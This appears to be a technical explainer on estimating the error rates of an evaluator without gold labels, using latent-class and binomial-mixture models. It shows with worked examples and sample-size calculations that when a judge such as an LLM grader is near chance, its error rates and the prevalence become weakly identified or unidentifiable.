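# Estimating a Judge's Error Rates Without Labels When the Judge Is Near Chance

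## What it means to estimate a judge's error rates without labels

A judge is anything that gives each item in a set a verdict of accept or reject, such as a doctor reading X-rays, a skin test for tuberculosis, or a language model marking another model's output. The obvious way to measure how often a judge is wrong is to compare its verdicts with the truth, but often nobody knows the truth. Latent-class models are statistical methods that estimate a judge's error rates from patterns of agreement among verdicts alone. Many of them were developed for diagnostic tests from the 1970s on. They work only if the verdicts depend on the truth. As that dependence weakens, very different error rates come to fit the same verdicts about equally well, but the fitting program still returns estimates.

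### Accuracy, error rates and chance

A language model can act as a judge by reading a reasoning question and a candidate answer and deciding whether the answer is right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested seven open-weight models as judges on VerifyBench, a public benchmark. In one condition, the prompt left out the answer key, so the model had to solve the problem itself before judging the response. Zhang and Martinez could count the models' mistakes afterwards because VerifyBench includes human labels. Someone who runs the same judge on new, unlabeled material has only its verdicts.

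An item's gold label is its true status, acceptable or not, as given by a trusted source. Prevalence, written π (some papers write θ), is the share of items that are truly acceptable, here the share of right answers in the pile. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge accepts an acceptable item, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that it rejects an unacceptable one. The judge's two error rates are the false acceptance rate, 1 − Sp, and the false rejection rate, 1 − Se.

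Youden's J combines the two sides:

J = Se + Sp − 1 = Se − (1 − Sp)

The second form, which is easier to interpret, is the judge's acceptance rate on right answers minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez call this difference the acceptance gap. J ranges from −1 for a judge that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect judge. At J = 0, the verdict has the same distribution whether the answer is right or wrong. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) call such a test useless in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*.

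A judge at chance is sure to be right half of the time only when half of the items are acceptable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, yet Se = 1, Sp = 0 and J = 0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a judge gives every system a score of 100%. A judge that ignores the answers and accepts nine in ten at random would be 82% accurate on the same set, again with J = 0. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) uses this second kind of judge as its example of a "spam" annotator, and shows that such an annotator's label cancels out of any calculation of an item's true category.

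A judge can also have low accuracy and still be informative. A judge with Se = 0.45 and Sp = 0.95 is only 50% accurate on the same pile because it rejects more than half of the right answers, but its J is 0.40. "Near chance" therefore means J close to 0, whatever the raw accuracy. Some real judges are near chance. The smallest model that Zhang and Martinez tested, with one billion parameters, accepted about 88% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones even when given the answer key, which gives J = 0.09.

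### How agreement can stand in for labels

With gold labels, estimating a judge's error rates means counting its mistakes. Without them, treating another judge as correct and counting disagreements with it attributes the other judge's mistakes to the judge under study, as Hui and Walter (1980) note in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Agreement rates alone are not enough either, since two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly, as Passonneau and Carpenter observe.

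A latent-class model treats each item's true label as a hidden, or "latent", variable and uses only the judges' verdicts as data. Most later work builds on the version in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), whose data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. In the two-class case, the model first assigns each item a true label, which is acceptable with probability π. Each judge then gives a random verdict, which is correct with probability equal to the judge's sensitivity if the item is acceptable and its specificity if it is not.

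One more assumption makes the model usable. Conditional independence says that, given the true label, one verdict carries no information about another. If an answer is wrong, then learning that judge A accepted it should not change the odds that judge B did. Under this assumption the probability of any pattern of verdicts is a sum of two products. For three judges who all accept, it is

π·Se₁·Se₂·Se₃ + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp₁)·(1 − Sp₂)·(1 − Sp₃)

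Each pattern has one such expression, and fitting the model means finding values of π and the error rates that reproduce the observed frequencies. Under the model, any agreement beyond what the judges' overall acceptance rates would produce by chance must come from the true labels. That is a strong claim about language models, because Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without independence, the Dawid-Skene method no longer gives a single answer, and the error rates can only be bounded.

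When the method works, it can correct for errors in the majority opinion, as a medical example shows. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) uses readings by three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for pleural thickening. All three found no thickening on 1,513 films and thickening on 34, and they disagreed on the other 145. The fitted model estimated the prevalence at 5.4% and the readers' rates of missed cases at 24%, 36% and 25%. Taking the majority opinion as the truth instead gives rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. These are lower because when two readers miss the thickening, the film counts as healthy and their misses count as correct. However, the standard errors of the model's three rates ranged from 11 to 17 percentage points, even though these readers were far from chance.

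Dawid and Skene found the best-fitting values with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates. It needs a starting guess for the labels, often the majority vote. It computes the prevalence and each judge's error rates from those labels, exactly as one would from gold labels, then uses them in Bayes' rule to compute how probable each label is for each item. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 1 is rare (20% of items) and the third annotator is the most reliable, so the probability of category 1 is only 0.11, even though the majority chose it. In the next round, each item counts fractionally toward both labels, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but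 sure". It reaches a peak of the likelihood, possibly only a local one, and runs in the same way whether that peak is sharp or nearly flat.

### Identifiable, weakly identified, and the label swap

Parameters are identifiable when no two different values of them produce the same distribution of data. The simplest case where this fails is a single verdict per item. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of the answers. Perhaps 70% are right and the judge is perfect. Perhaps half are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 50% of the rest. Or the judge may accept 70% of answers whether or not they are right, in which case the prevalence could be any value. There are three unknowns (π, Se and Sp) and one observed proportion, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind would only make the estimate of that proportion more precise.

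More verdicts per item can remove most of this ambiguity, but one piece of it survives in every latent-class model. The model has two classes, and nothing in the verdicts says which of them is "acceptable". Exchange the names, and the parameters change as follows:

π → 1 − π, Se → 1 − Sp, Sp → 1 − Se

Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" leaves the probability of every pattern of verdicts unchanged. This label swapping replaces the share of right answers with the share of wrong ones, and each judge's Se with 1 − Sp and Sp with 1 − Se. For example, a set of answers that is 70% right and a judge with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8 give the same verdict probabilities as a set that is 30% right and a judge with Se = 0.2 and Sp = 0.1. The swap always reverses the sign of J = Se + Sp − 1, in this case from 0.7 to −0.7, because (1 − Sp) + (1 − Se) − 1 = −J.

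So the data can at best determine the size of J, not its sign, and choosing the solution with J above 0 requires outside information. Hui and Walter (1980) noted that the choice needs a constraint from prior knowledge, such as the standard test having some practical value. In a panel, switching solutions reverses the sign of J for every judge at once, so it is enough to trust that one judge is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the Dawid-Skene model to the verdicts of language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote. This is a sensible default, but it fails if the majority is systematically wrong.

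Assuming that J is positive is safe for a good judge, since there is little doubt whether J is 0.8 or −0.8. The assumption is much harder to justify for a judge near chance. Zhang and Martinez compared judgments with human labels for 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark split, and J was at or below 0 in seven of them, all on the harder split with the answer key withheld. If J is actually negative, a model restricted to positive J will tend toward the mirror-image solution, estimating a low prevalence as high or a high one as low.

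At J = 0, the swap changes only π, leaving Se and Sp as they were, and every prevalence fits the data equally well. When J is close to 0, the parameters are weakly identified, meaning that they are identifiable in principle but samples of realistic size cannot determine their values. Suppose half of the answers are right and a judge accepts 71% of the right ones and 69% of the wrong ones, so that J = 0.02. If it judges each answer three times, with conditionally independent verdicts, it accepts all three times on 34.32% of items. A judge with J = 0 that accepts 70% of all answers does so on 34.30%. The difference is 0.02 percentage points, while the standard error of each proportion with 1,000 items is 1.5 percentage points.

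### Three designs that can do without labels

Three ways of collecting verdicts can identify the error rates, up to the label swap, if conditional independence holds.

One judge can mark every item at least three times. With three verdicts per item, the shares of items accepted zero, one, two or three times supply three independent proportions, as many as there are unknowns (π, Se and Sp). Language models suit this design because their output varies from run to run and repeat queries are cheap. However, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, which weakens the design. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the correlation between repeated verdicts on one item beyond what the item's true label explains. Zhang and Martinez, who built their method for this design, measured ρ values between 0.50 and 0.93 on the benchmark split with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

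Three or more judges can each mark the same items once, as the radiologists did. For three judges, Walter and Irwig count seven unknowns (one prevalence, plus two error rates per judge) and seven independent pattern frequencies. With two judges, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies.

Two judges are enough if they mark two populations that differ in prevalence and each judge has the same error rates in both. This is Hui and Walter's design, which has six unknowns and six observed frequencies. They applied it to two tuberculosis skin tests, using a school district where the estimated prevalence was under 3% and a sanatorium where it was about 72%. The estimated rates of missed cases were 3.4% and 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that an earlier study had found in patients with culture-proven disease. Both tests were very far from chance, with J around 0.95. For language-model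 judges, the two populations might be easy and hard questions, or the work of two different agents, and a judge's error rates may not be the same in both. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads (the records of what an agent did), so they do not in general carry over from one agent to another.

All three designs are attractive because the alternative, expert labeling, is expensive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the usual situation in evaluation as a handful of expensive expert labels beside a large pool of cheap, noisy verdicts. Lee and colleagues still use a set of human labels, from which they estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Others try to avoid that expense. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026)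 replace gold labels with three or more imperfect annotations. They write for social scientists who use language models to code texts, for example the tone of political advertisements. They also relax conditional independence, so judges may share errors as long as observed features of the text account for them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses the fitted model to quantify the uncertainty of individual verdicts.

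Some applications fall between the two camps. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid-Skene EM on two language-model classifiers of code comments. The verdicts alone could not have determined the error rates, because there were only two judges and one population. The study initialised the algorithm with 400 human annotations and added priors that favour accurate classifiers, so its estimates depend partly on both.

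## Repeated verdicts from one judge near chance

The simplest of these designs has one judge mark every item three times. If that judge is near chance, its own error rates become impossible to estimate. When the three verdicts are conditionally independent, the equations are short enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows exactly where estimation fails.

### Three numbers from three verdicts

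Suppose a language model marks each of many answers three times. Each time, it accepts a right answer with probability Se and a wrong one with probability 1 − Sp. Counting how many times the model accepts each answer gives three independent proportions, which are easier to work with as a mean, a covariance and a third central moment.

The mean is the overall acceptance rate:

μ = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + πJ

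A right answer's acceptance probability is above this mean by (1 − π)J, and a wrong answer's is below it by πJ. Now code each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, and subtract μ. Because two verdicts on the same answer are independent once its true label is fixed, the average product of their deviations is the average squared deviation of the acceptance probability. This is the covariance:

c = π[(1 − π)J]² + (1 − π)[πJ]² = π(1 − π)J²

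The same step with all three verdicts gives the third central moment:

t = π[(1 − π)J]³ − (1 − π)[πJ]³ = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J³

The covariance measures how much more often two verdicts agree than the acceptance rate alone would explain. The third moment, t, measures skew. If the judge is better than chance and right answers are rare, the few right answers have an acceptance probability well above average and the many wrong answers have one slightly below it, so t is positive. If right answers are common, t is negative, and at π = 0.5 it is zero. Of the three numbers, only t gives information about which class is larger.

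### Solving for the error rates

Dividing t by c removes the common factor:

t/c = (1 − 2π)J

Squaring this gives (1 − 4π(1 − π))J², which is J² − 4c. So

J = √((t/c)² + 4c)

π = (1 − (t/c)/J)/2

and the error rates follow from Se = μ + (1 − π)J and 1 − Sp = μ − πJ. Taking the positive square root is the assumption that the judge is better than chance. The negative root gives the label-swapped solution.

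In *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, Blischke (1962) estimated the parameters this way, by matching moments, because maximum likelihood led to "highly intractable equations". Van Wieringen (2005), in *On identifiability of certain latent class models*, treats Blischke's mixture as a latent-class model. With exactly three verdicts per item, moment matching and maximum likelihood agree whenever the closed-form moment solution gives probabilities between 0 and 1. There are as many unknowns as free proportions, so that solution reproduces the observed shares exactly, and no other parameter values can have a higher likelihood. A better algorithm for maximizing the likelihood therefore cannot help when the closed-form solution is unstable.

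The problem is the division by c. As J shrinks, c falls with J² and t falls with J³, so t/c is a ratio of two numbers approaching zero. Prevalence is even harder to estimate, because its formula divides that ratio by J, which is also approaching zero. Zhang and Martinez use a slightly different method in their proof, but it has the same problem. They obtain the judge's two acceptance rates as the roots of a quadratic whose coefficients solve a pair of linear equations. The determinant of that pair is c, so the equations have no unique solution when c = 0. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) traces the root-finding approach to Prony in 1795 and adds that numerical analysts have long known it to be sensitive to sampling error.

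At J = 0, c and t are both zero, so t/c is 0/0 and only μ remains. The verdicts would look the same if every answer were right, in which case Se = μ and Sp could be anything, or if every answer were wrong, in which case 1 − Sp = μ and Se could be anything. A covariance of zero is therefore not enough to conclude that the judge is at chance.

### A judge with 45% error rates, and its rivals

Suppose 30% of the answers are right and the judge's two error rates are both 45%. It accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, so J = 0.1. The three numbers are

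μ = 0.48, c = 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.0021, t = 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.000084

With these exact values, the formulas return the correct J and π. The ratio t/c is 0.04, so J = √(0.0016 + 0.0084) = 0.1 and π = (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3.

If the prevalence is 0.9 instead, a judge with the same μ and c must have a J of √(0.0021/0.09), or about 0.153. This rival judge has a false acceptance rate of 34% and a false rejection rate of 50%. Its third moment, t, is −0.000257, which differs from the true one by about 0.00034. The probability of any pattern of three verdicts, such as accept, accept, reject, includes t only once, either added or subtracted, so each of the eight pattern probabilities also differs by about 0.00034.

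Any prevalence from 0.8% to 99.1% can reproduce both μ and c with valid error rates. At the upper end, the judge never accepts a wrong answer. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 answers, with a judge at chance for comparison.

| Prevalence | False acceptance | False rejection | J | Accepted 0 times | Once | Twice | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 45% | 45% | 0.10 | 1,438 | 3,861 | 3,564 | 1,137 |
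| 90% | 34% | 50% | 0.15 | 1,441 | 3,851 | 3,574 | 1,134 |
| 99.1% | 0% | 52% | 0.48 | 1,449 | 3,829 | 3,596 | 1,126 |
| any | 48% | 52% | 0 | 1,406 | 3,894 | 3,594 | 1,106 |

The count of answers accepted exactly once has a standard error of about 49, so the first three rows are practically indistinguishable. But someone choosing a judge would treat a false acceptance rate of 45% very differently from one of 0%. The formula for J implies that every judge matching μ and c has a J of at least 2√c, here 0.092, but μ and c give no useful upper bound.

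A problem about biased coins has the same structure. A bag holds "heavy" coins, which land heads more often, and "light" ones. A player who doesn't know the proportions flips each coin a few times. In *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) say the main difficulty is telling whether the two kinds have very similar biases or heavy coins are extremely rare. For a judge, the corresponding question is whether it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, or distinguishes them fairly well but nearly all the answers are of one kind.

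### How many items it would take

The covariance is the easier of the two small numbers to detect. Each answer gives three pairs of verdicts, and the products from those pairs are nearly uncorrelated when J is small, so the standard error of the estimated covariance over N answers is about μ(1 − μ)/√(3N), or 0.144/√N in the example. For c = 0.0021 to be two standard errors above zero, N must be about 19,000.

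Each answer supplies only one product of three verdicts, so the standard error of t is about [μ(1 − μ)]^(3/2)/√N, or 0.125/√N. The true value of t is also 25 times smaller than c. Detecting it at two standard errors from zero takes about 9 million answers.

Ruling out particular rivals takes fewer answers, because their third moments are further from the true value than zero is. At the same two-standard-error level, ruling out the judge with π = 0.9 takes about 540,000 answers. Ruling out even the judge that never accepts a wrong answer takes more than 50,000.

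Prevalence is harder to estimate than these rejections suggest. Differentiating the closed form shows that an error in t moves π by 2/J³ times as much, or 2,000 times as much at J = 0.1. Even if c is known exactly and there are three verdicts on each of a million answers, an estimate of t that is one standard error too high gives a prevalence of 13%, and one that is one standard error too low gives 60%, when the truth is 30%. Reducing the standard error of π to 5 percentage points would take about 25 million answers.

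The required samples are this large because the signals in c and t shrink as J² and J³, while their sampling noise hardly changes as J approaches zero. Halving the noise requires four times as many items, so the required sample grows as J⁻⁴ for c and J⁻⁶ for t. Reducing J from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the requirement for c from 19,000 items to about 300,000, and for t from 9 million to over 560 million.

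If the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, 1 − Sp, were known, the dependence would be only J⁻², as in ordinary comparisons of two acceptance rates, because right answers would shift the mean by πJ. When that rate is unknown, a slightly different value of 1 − Sp can account for the whole shift, and the lowest-order effect it cannot account for is the covariance between repeated verdicts. Jamieson and colleagues prove a general version for coins that are each flipped a fixed number of times. If α is the share of heavy coins and the parameters are unknown, the number of coins needed to detect a mixture grows at least as fast as 1/(α² × gap⁴) when the gap between the biases is small.

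A good judge hardly notices any of this. Leave the prevalence at 30% and lower both error rates to 10%, so that J = 0.8. Then c = 0.134 and t = 0.043, which are 64 and 512 times their earlier values. By the same two-standard-error criterion, fewer than ten answers are enough for c and a few dozen for t. The factor that turns errors in t into errors in π drops from 2,000 to about 4. (A real study would want more than a few dozen items for precise estimates, but it would not want millions.)

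Asking the weak judge for more verdicts per answer also helps in theory. Ten verdicts contain 45 pairs and 120 triples, compared with three pairs and one triple from three verdicts. In the example with J = 0.1, this reduces the number of answers needed to roughly 1,400 for c and 90,000 for t. But the gain depends entirely on conditional independence. Zhang and Martinez found that, on the balanced half of their benchmark, ten verdicts from one language model carried less information than two independent ones.

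### The identifiability theorem

This is consistent with the standard theorem, under which the judge in the example is identifiable. The number of acceptances per item follows a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Teicher pointed out in 1963 that binomial mixtures are not identifiable in general, and gave separate results for mixtures with finitely many components. A mixture of K binomials with distinct success probabilities is identifiable, up to the names of the components, if and only if there are at least 2K − 1 trials per item. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) credits this condition to Teicher's 1963 paper, while *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits it to a 1964 paper by Blischke.

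With two classes (K = 2), the minimum is three verdicts. Zhang and Martinez restate the result for judges: the prevalence and both error rates are identifiable if each item has at least three conditionally independent verdicts, the prevalence is strictly between 0 and 1, and J is above 0. In the closed form, the third verdict is needed to compute t. A prevalence strictly between 0 and 1 and a nonzero J keep c from being zero, and the positive sign of J rules out the solution with the labels swapped.

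Two verdicts per item identify only μ and c, so every judge that matches them fits exactly as well as the true one. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) calls the parameter values of such judges a non-identifiability set, meaning that they give the same distribution of data and are not all relabelings of one another. More items do not help. *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (2012) proves that mixtures of K coins cannot be reconstructed from 2K − 2 flips per coin, even with an infinite sample.

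Three verdicts are enough only if the two-class model is assumed to be correct. Gordon and colleagues note, for the same coin problem, that checking whether there are K kinds of coin takes at least 2K flips, which is four verdicts here. With three verdicts, a good fit is no evidence for the model, because its three unknowns can usually be set to match the three observed proportions whether or not the assumptions hold.

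The theorem concerns exact probabilities. Under it, no two permitted judges give identical distributions of verdicts, but it doesn't limit how close the distributions of two very different judges can be. A difference of 0.00034 per pattern is enough to satisfy it. The condition J > 0 likewise holds at J = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001, although the number of items required to detect t grows a million-fold with each tenfold drop in J.

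Blischke observed in 1962 that estimation is possible only if the mixture is identifiable. Identifiability does not ensure that estimation is practical, in this model or in others. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies a statistical model of how agents, including language models, choose under uncertainty. Adding choices with known probabilities made the agent's utilities identifiable in principle, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed the intervals for those utilities by less than 1%.

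Zhang and Martinez warn against treating J > 0 as a pass/fail test for a judge, and their benchmark results support the warning. They fitted their model without labels in 42 settings and compared the estimated prevalence with the human labels. The average error was 2.7 percentage points in the ten settings with J above 0.8. Their group averages imply an average error of about 40 points in the seven settings where J was positive but below 0.2. Always answering "50%" would have been off by at most about 30 points. The fits used at most 150 items per setting, and only 52 in one of the seven, and the verdicts were highly correlated. A small J is therefore not the only reason for the errors, but all seven settings had a positive J.

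## Panels in which one judge is near chance

Someone who doubts a judge might put it on a panel with two better ones and have all three mark every item once. The verdicts can determine that judge's error rates even if it is at chance. But in that case, the verdicts no longer determine the other two judges' error rates or the prevalence.

### The equations for three judges

As before, a judge's acceptance probability is (1 − π)J above its average on right answers and πJ below it on wrong ones. Each judge now has its own J. If verdicts are conditionally independent, the covariance between judges i and j is

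cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)Jᵢ × (1 − π)Jⱼ + (1 − π)πJᵢ × πJⱼ = π(1 − π)JᵢJⱼ

and the third central moment of all three judges is

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J₁J₂J₃

The three acceptance rates μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ bring the total to seven numbers for seven unknowns. Zwiernik and Smith (2010), in *Tree cumulants and the geometry of binary tree models*, note that these seven numbers correspond one-to-one with the probabilities of the eight verdict patterns, so the verdicts contain no other useful information.

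To isolate judge 1, multiply its two covariances and divide by the third:

c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = π(1 − π)J₁²

The other two judges cancel out. The prevalence comes from

(1 − 2π)² = t²/(t² + 4c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃)

where the sign of t settles which class is larger, provided that all three judges are better than chance. Subtil and colleagues write the sensitivity in a form that is useful here:

Se₁ = μ₁ + √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃) × √((1 − π)/π)

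The false acceptance rate, 1 − Sp₁, is μ₁ minus the product of the same first root and √(π/(1 − π)). Exchanging the subscripts gives the formulas for judges 2 and 3.

### One judge at chance, two good ones

Suppose judge 1 accepts 60% of items, whether they are right or wrong, while judges 2 and 3 are informative. Then J₁ = 0, so c₁₂, c₁₃ and t are all zero, but c₂₃ is not. In the formula for judge 1, the first root is zero divided by a nonzero number, so judge 1's sensitivity and false acceptance rate both equal μ₁ = 0.6, whatever the prevalence. The panel's verdicts are therefore enough to establish that judge 1 accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones.

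The formula for judge 2 contains c₁₂c₂₃/c₁₃, which is 0/0. The formula for judge 3 contains c₁₃c₂₃/c₁₂, which is also 0/0. The prevalence formula fails in the same way.

The panel's verdicts determine the error rates of only the useless judge, judge 1. The nonzero covariance between judges 2 and 3 proves that the items differ in their true status and that both of these judges respond to the difference. If judge 1's verdicts are unrelated to theirs, judge 1 must be at chance. If a single judge marked every item three times instead, a covariance of zero could also mean that all the items are of one kind. Judge 1's rates also don't depend on which class is called "acceptable", because swapping the labels leaves a judge at chance unchanged.

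Estimating J₂ and J₃ separately also requires judge 1. The covariance between judges 2 and 3 gives only the product of J₂ and J₃, multiplied by π(1 − π). Their covariances with judge 1 give the ratio, because c₁₂/c₁₃ = J₂/J₃. If judge 1's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, both of those covariances are zero and the ratio is undefined.

The following three sets of values are a proof by example. In all of them, judge 1 accepts 60% of items at random.

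| Set | Prevalence | Judge 2: false acceptance | Judge 2: false rejection | Judge 3: false acceptance | Judge 3: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| (b) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| (c) | 45% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 5.8% |

In set (a), judges 2 and 3 both accept an item with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. In set (b), judge 2 is perfect, so both accept only right answers, with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. In set (c), the probability is 0.45 × 0.942² + 0.55 × 0.138², which is also 0.41. Each judge accepts half of the items in every set, so both also reject 41% of items, and they disagree in each of the two possible ways on 9%. Judge 1's random verdicts multiply these shares by 0.6 or 0.4. All eight pattern probabilities are therefore the same in the three sets, so even with unlimited data it would be impossible to tell whether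 judge 2 is perfect or wrong on one item in ten.

Many other sets would fit too. Once judge 1's rates are known, five unknowns remain (the prevalence and two error rates for each good judge), but judges 2 and 3 give only two acceptance rates and one covariance. Zwiernik and Smith prove that the solutions form a two-dimensional family, whereas with three informative judges only two solutions remain, which differ by swapping the labels. Klaere and Liebscher (2010) describe the family explicitly in *An algebraic analysis of the two state Markov model on tripod trees*. One can choose judge 3's two rates freely, as long as all the probabilities stay valid, and then compute judge 2's rates and the prevalence from them.

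Those limits are fairly tight here because judges 2 and 3 agree on 82% of items. If both judges are better than chance, the prevalence must lie between 39% and 61%, and each of their error rates between 0% and 18%. If both were right only 60% of the time on each kind of item, the prevalence could be anything from 4% to 96%, and each error rate anything from 0% to 48%.

### Three informative judges are enough

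Crowdsourcing platforms face the same problem when they pay many workers to label the same items. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) first establish when the workers' reliability can be estimated, then prove a lower bound on the error of any method for estimating it. Their model is simpler than the one above. Half of the items belong to each class, and worker i answers correctly with probability (1 + θᵢ)/2 regardless of the item's class, so the reliability θᵢ equals Jᵢ.

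In this model, the reliabilities are identifiable if at least three of them are nonzero and their sum is positive. Requiring a positive sum rules out the label-swapped solution but still allows some workers to be worse than chance.

The first condition fails in the example. Bonald and Combes show that if only two workers are informative, the distribution of answers depends only on the product of their reliabilities. Sets (a) and (b) illustrate this, since 0.8 × 0.8 and 1 × 0.64 are both 0.64. Set (c) falls outside their model because its prevalence is not one half. So assuming balanced classes and symmetric errors removes only one of the two dimensions of ambiguity.

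### Close to chance but not at it

Few real judges have a J of exactly zero. Klaere and Liebscher prove that the set of distributions for which the formulas break down has measure zero, so a distribution drawn at random would almost surely not be in it. As with the single judge, this result is little help to someone with a finite sample.

Suppose judge 1 accepts 61% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones, so J₁ = 0.02. Its covariances with judges 2 and 3 are both 0.004 under set (a), and 0.005 and 0.0032 under set (b). With 1,000 items, each estimated covariance has a standard error of about 0.008, which is far too large to distinguish (a) from (b). Set (c) differs from (a) mainly in t, which is about 0.0003 instead of zero. That difference is also too small to detect, because the standard error of t is about 0.004.

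The same 1,000 items provide a good deal of information about judge 1. Dividing c₁₂ by c₂₃ gives J₁/J₃, and J₁ can be no larger than this ratio because J₃ is at most 1. The ratio's standard error is about 0.05, so the sample would place J₁ within roughly 0.1 of zero.

Klaere and Liebscher show with an example how fragile the other estimates are. They study evolutionary trees, so three species take the place of the judges, and the hidden label is the state of their common ancestor at one site in the genetic sequence. In terms of verdicts, the example has three judges marking 27 items. Solving it gives a prevalence of 31%. The first two judges accept every right answer, and they accept 14% and 25% of wrong ones, respectively. The third judge accepts 56% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.06. If the second judge changes its verdict on one item from accept to reject, its covariance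 with the third judge becomes negative, and no valid prevalence and error rates reproduce the data. With a different change to a single item, the solution involves the square root of a negative number.

The two good judges in this example have J values of 0.86 and 0.75, but the estimates of their error rates are still unreliable because they depend on tiny covariances with the third judge.

Exact data from the model can't have just one zero covariance. If judges 1 and 2 have zero covariance because judge 1 is at chance, then judge 1's covariance with judge 3 must also be zero. *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model* (2009) gives the general rule for three judges: if any covariance is zero, the data fit the model only if at least two covariances and t are zero. A panel with one zero covariance and two clearly nonzero ones therefore violates the model, usually because the judges'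 errors are related, so the zero covariance does not show that one of the judges is weak.

### Adding a fourth judge

A fourth informative judge repairs the panel. Judge 2's quality then follows from

π(1 − π)J₂² = c₂₃c₂₄/c₃₄

which does not involve judge 1 at all. Judges 2, 3 and 4 form a complete three-judge panel that determines the prevalence and their own error rates, and judge 1's rates follow as before.

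Egami and Shin rely on a general condition that leads to the same conclusion. It applies to judges divided into three groups, with each group's combined verdicts treated as a single measurement. A group's Kruskal rank is 2 if its verdicts are distributed differently for right and wrong answers, which requires at least one informative judge, and 1 otherwise. With two classes, a total rank of 6 guarantees a unique solution, up to label swapping. If there are only three judges and judge 1 is at chance, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. With a fourth informative judge, judge 1 can share a group with judge 2, and the total is 6.

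Having enough judges does not help if the estimation method still relies on the weak one. Bonald and Combes avoid this by estimating each worker's reliability from the pair of other workers with the largest estimated covariance. In the example, their method would normally not use judge 1 to estimate the reliability of the others.

Another approach uses every possible group of three judges. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies this to weak supervision, in which developers train a model on labels from rough sources, such as a program that searches television captions for a politician's name. The method solves for a source's accuracy in each group of three that includes it, then takes the mean or median of the results. It requires the sources to be better than random on average, so one source can still be at chance.

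In a panel of m judges with one at chance, a fraction 2/(m − 1) of the triples used for each good judge include the weak one. That is half of them in a panel of five and a fifth in a panel of eleven. Each of these triples gives a ratio of two numbers close to zero, and a single extreme ratio can ruin a mean. A median is safer in a large panel, but not when half of its inputs are unreliable, as in a panel of five.

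The fourth judge must also make its errors independently of the others. A copy of judge 2 that repeats the same mistakes adds no usable comparison. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* explains that, with no limit on how the judges may share errors, the model becomes a mixture of two classes with no restriction on the verdict patterns within each class.

### Panels in which most judges are weak

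When two or three judges on a panel of three are at chance, only the acceptance rates can be estimated. Every covariance is zero, and so is t, so the three judges' verdicts are statistically independent. Zwiernik and Smith show that such data have two possible explanations. One is that all the items are of one kind, in which case the judges' behavior on the other kind could be anything. The other is that at least two judges are at chance, while the third could have any J consistent with its acceptance rate.

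A perfect judge could therefore be on the panel without anyone being able to tell from the verdicts. If judges 1 and 2 are at chance and judge 3 accepts 30% of items, judge 3 may be perfect with a prevalence of 30%, or it may also be at chance, with any prevalence. Even the rates of the judges at chance can no longer be recovered. Judge 1's rates were recoverable earlier only because the other two judges agreed more often than chance, which they no longer do.

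If all three judges are only slightly better than chance, the problem is the same as in the single-judge design. Three judges who each wrongly accept 45% of wrong answers and wrongly reject 45% of right ones produce the same pattern probabilities as one such judge marking every item three times independently. The panel needs more data, because its judges may differ, so each pair's covariance has to be estimated separately. At a prevalence of 30%, each pair would need about 57,000 items for its covariance to be two standard errors from zero, compared with about 19,000 for the single judge.

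### Two judges and two populations

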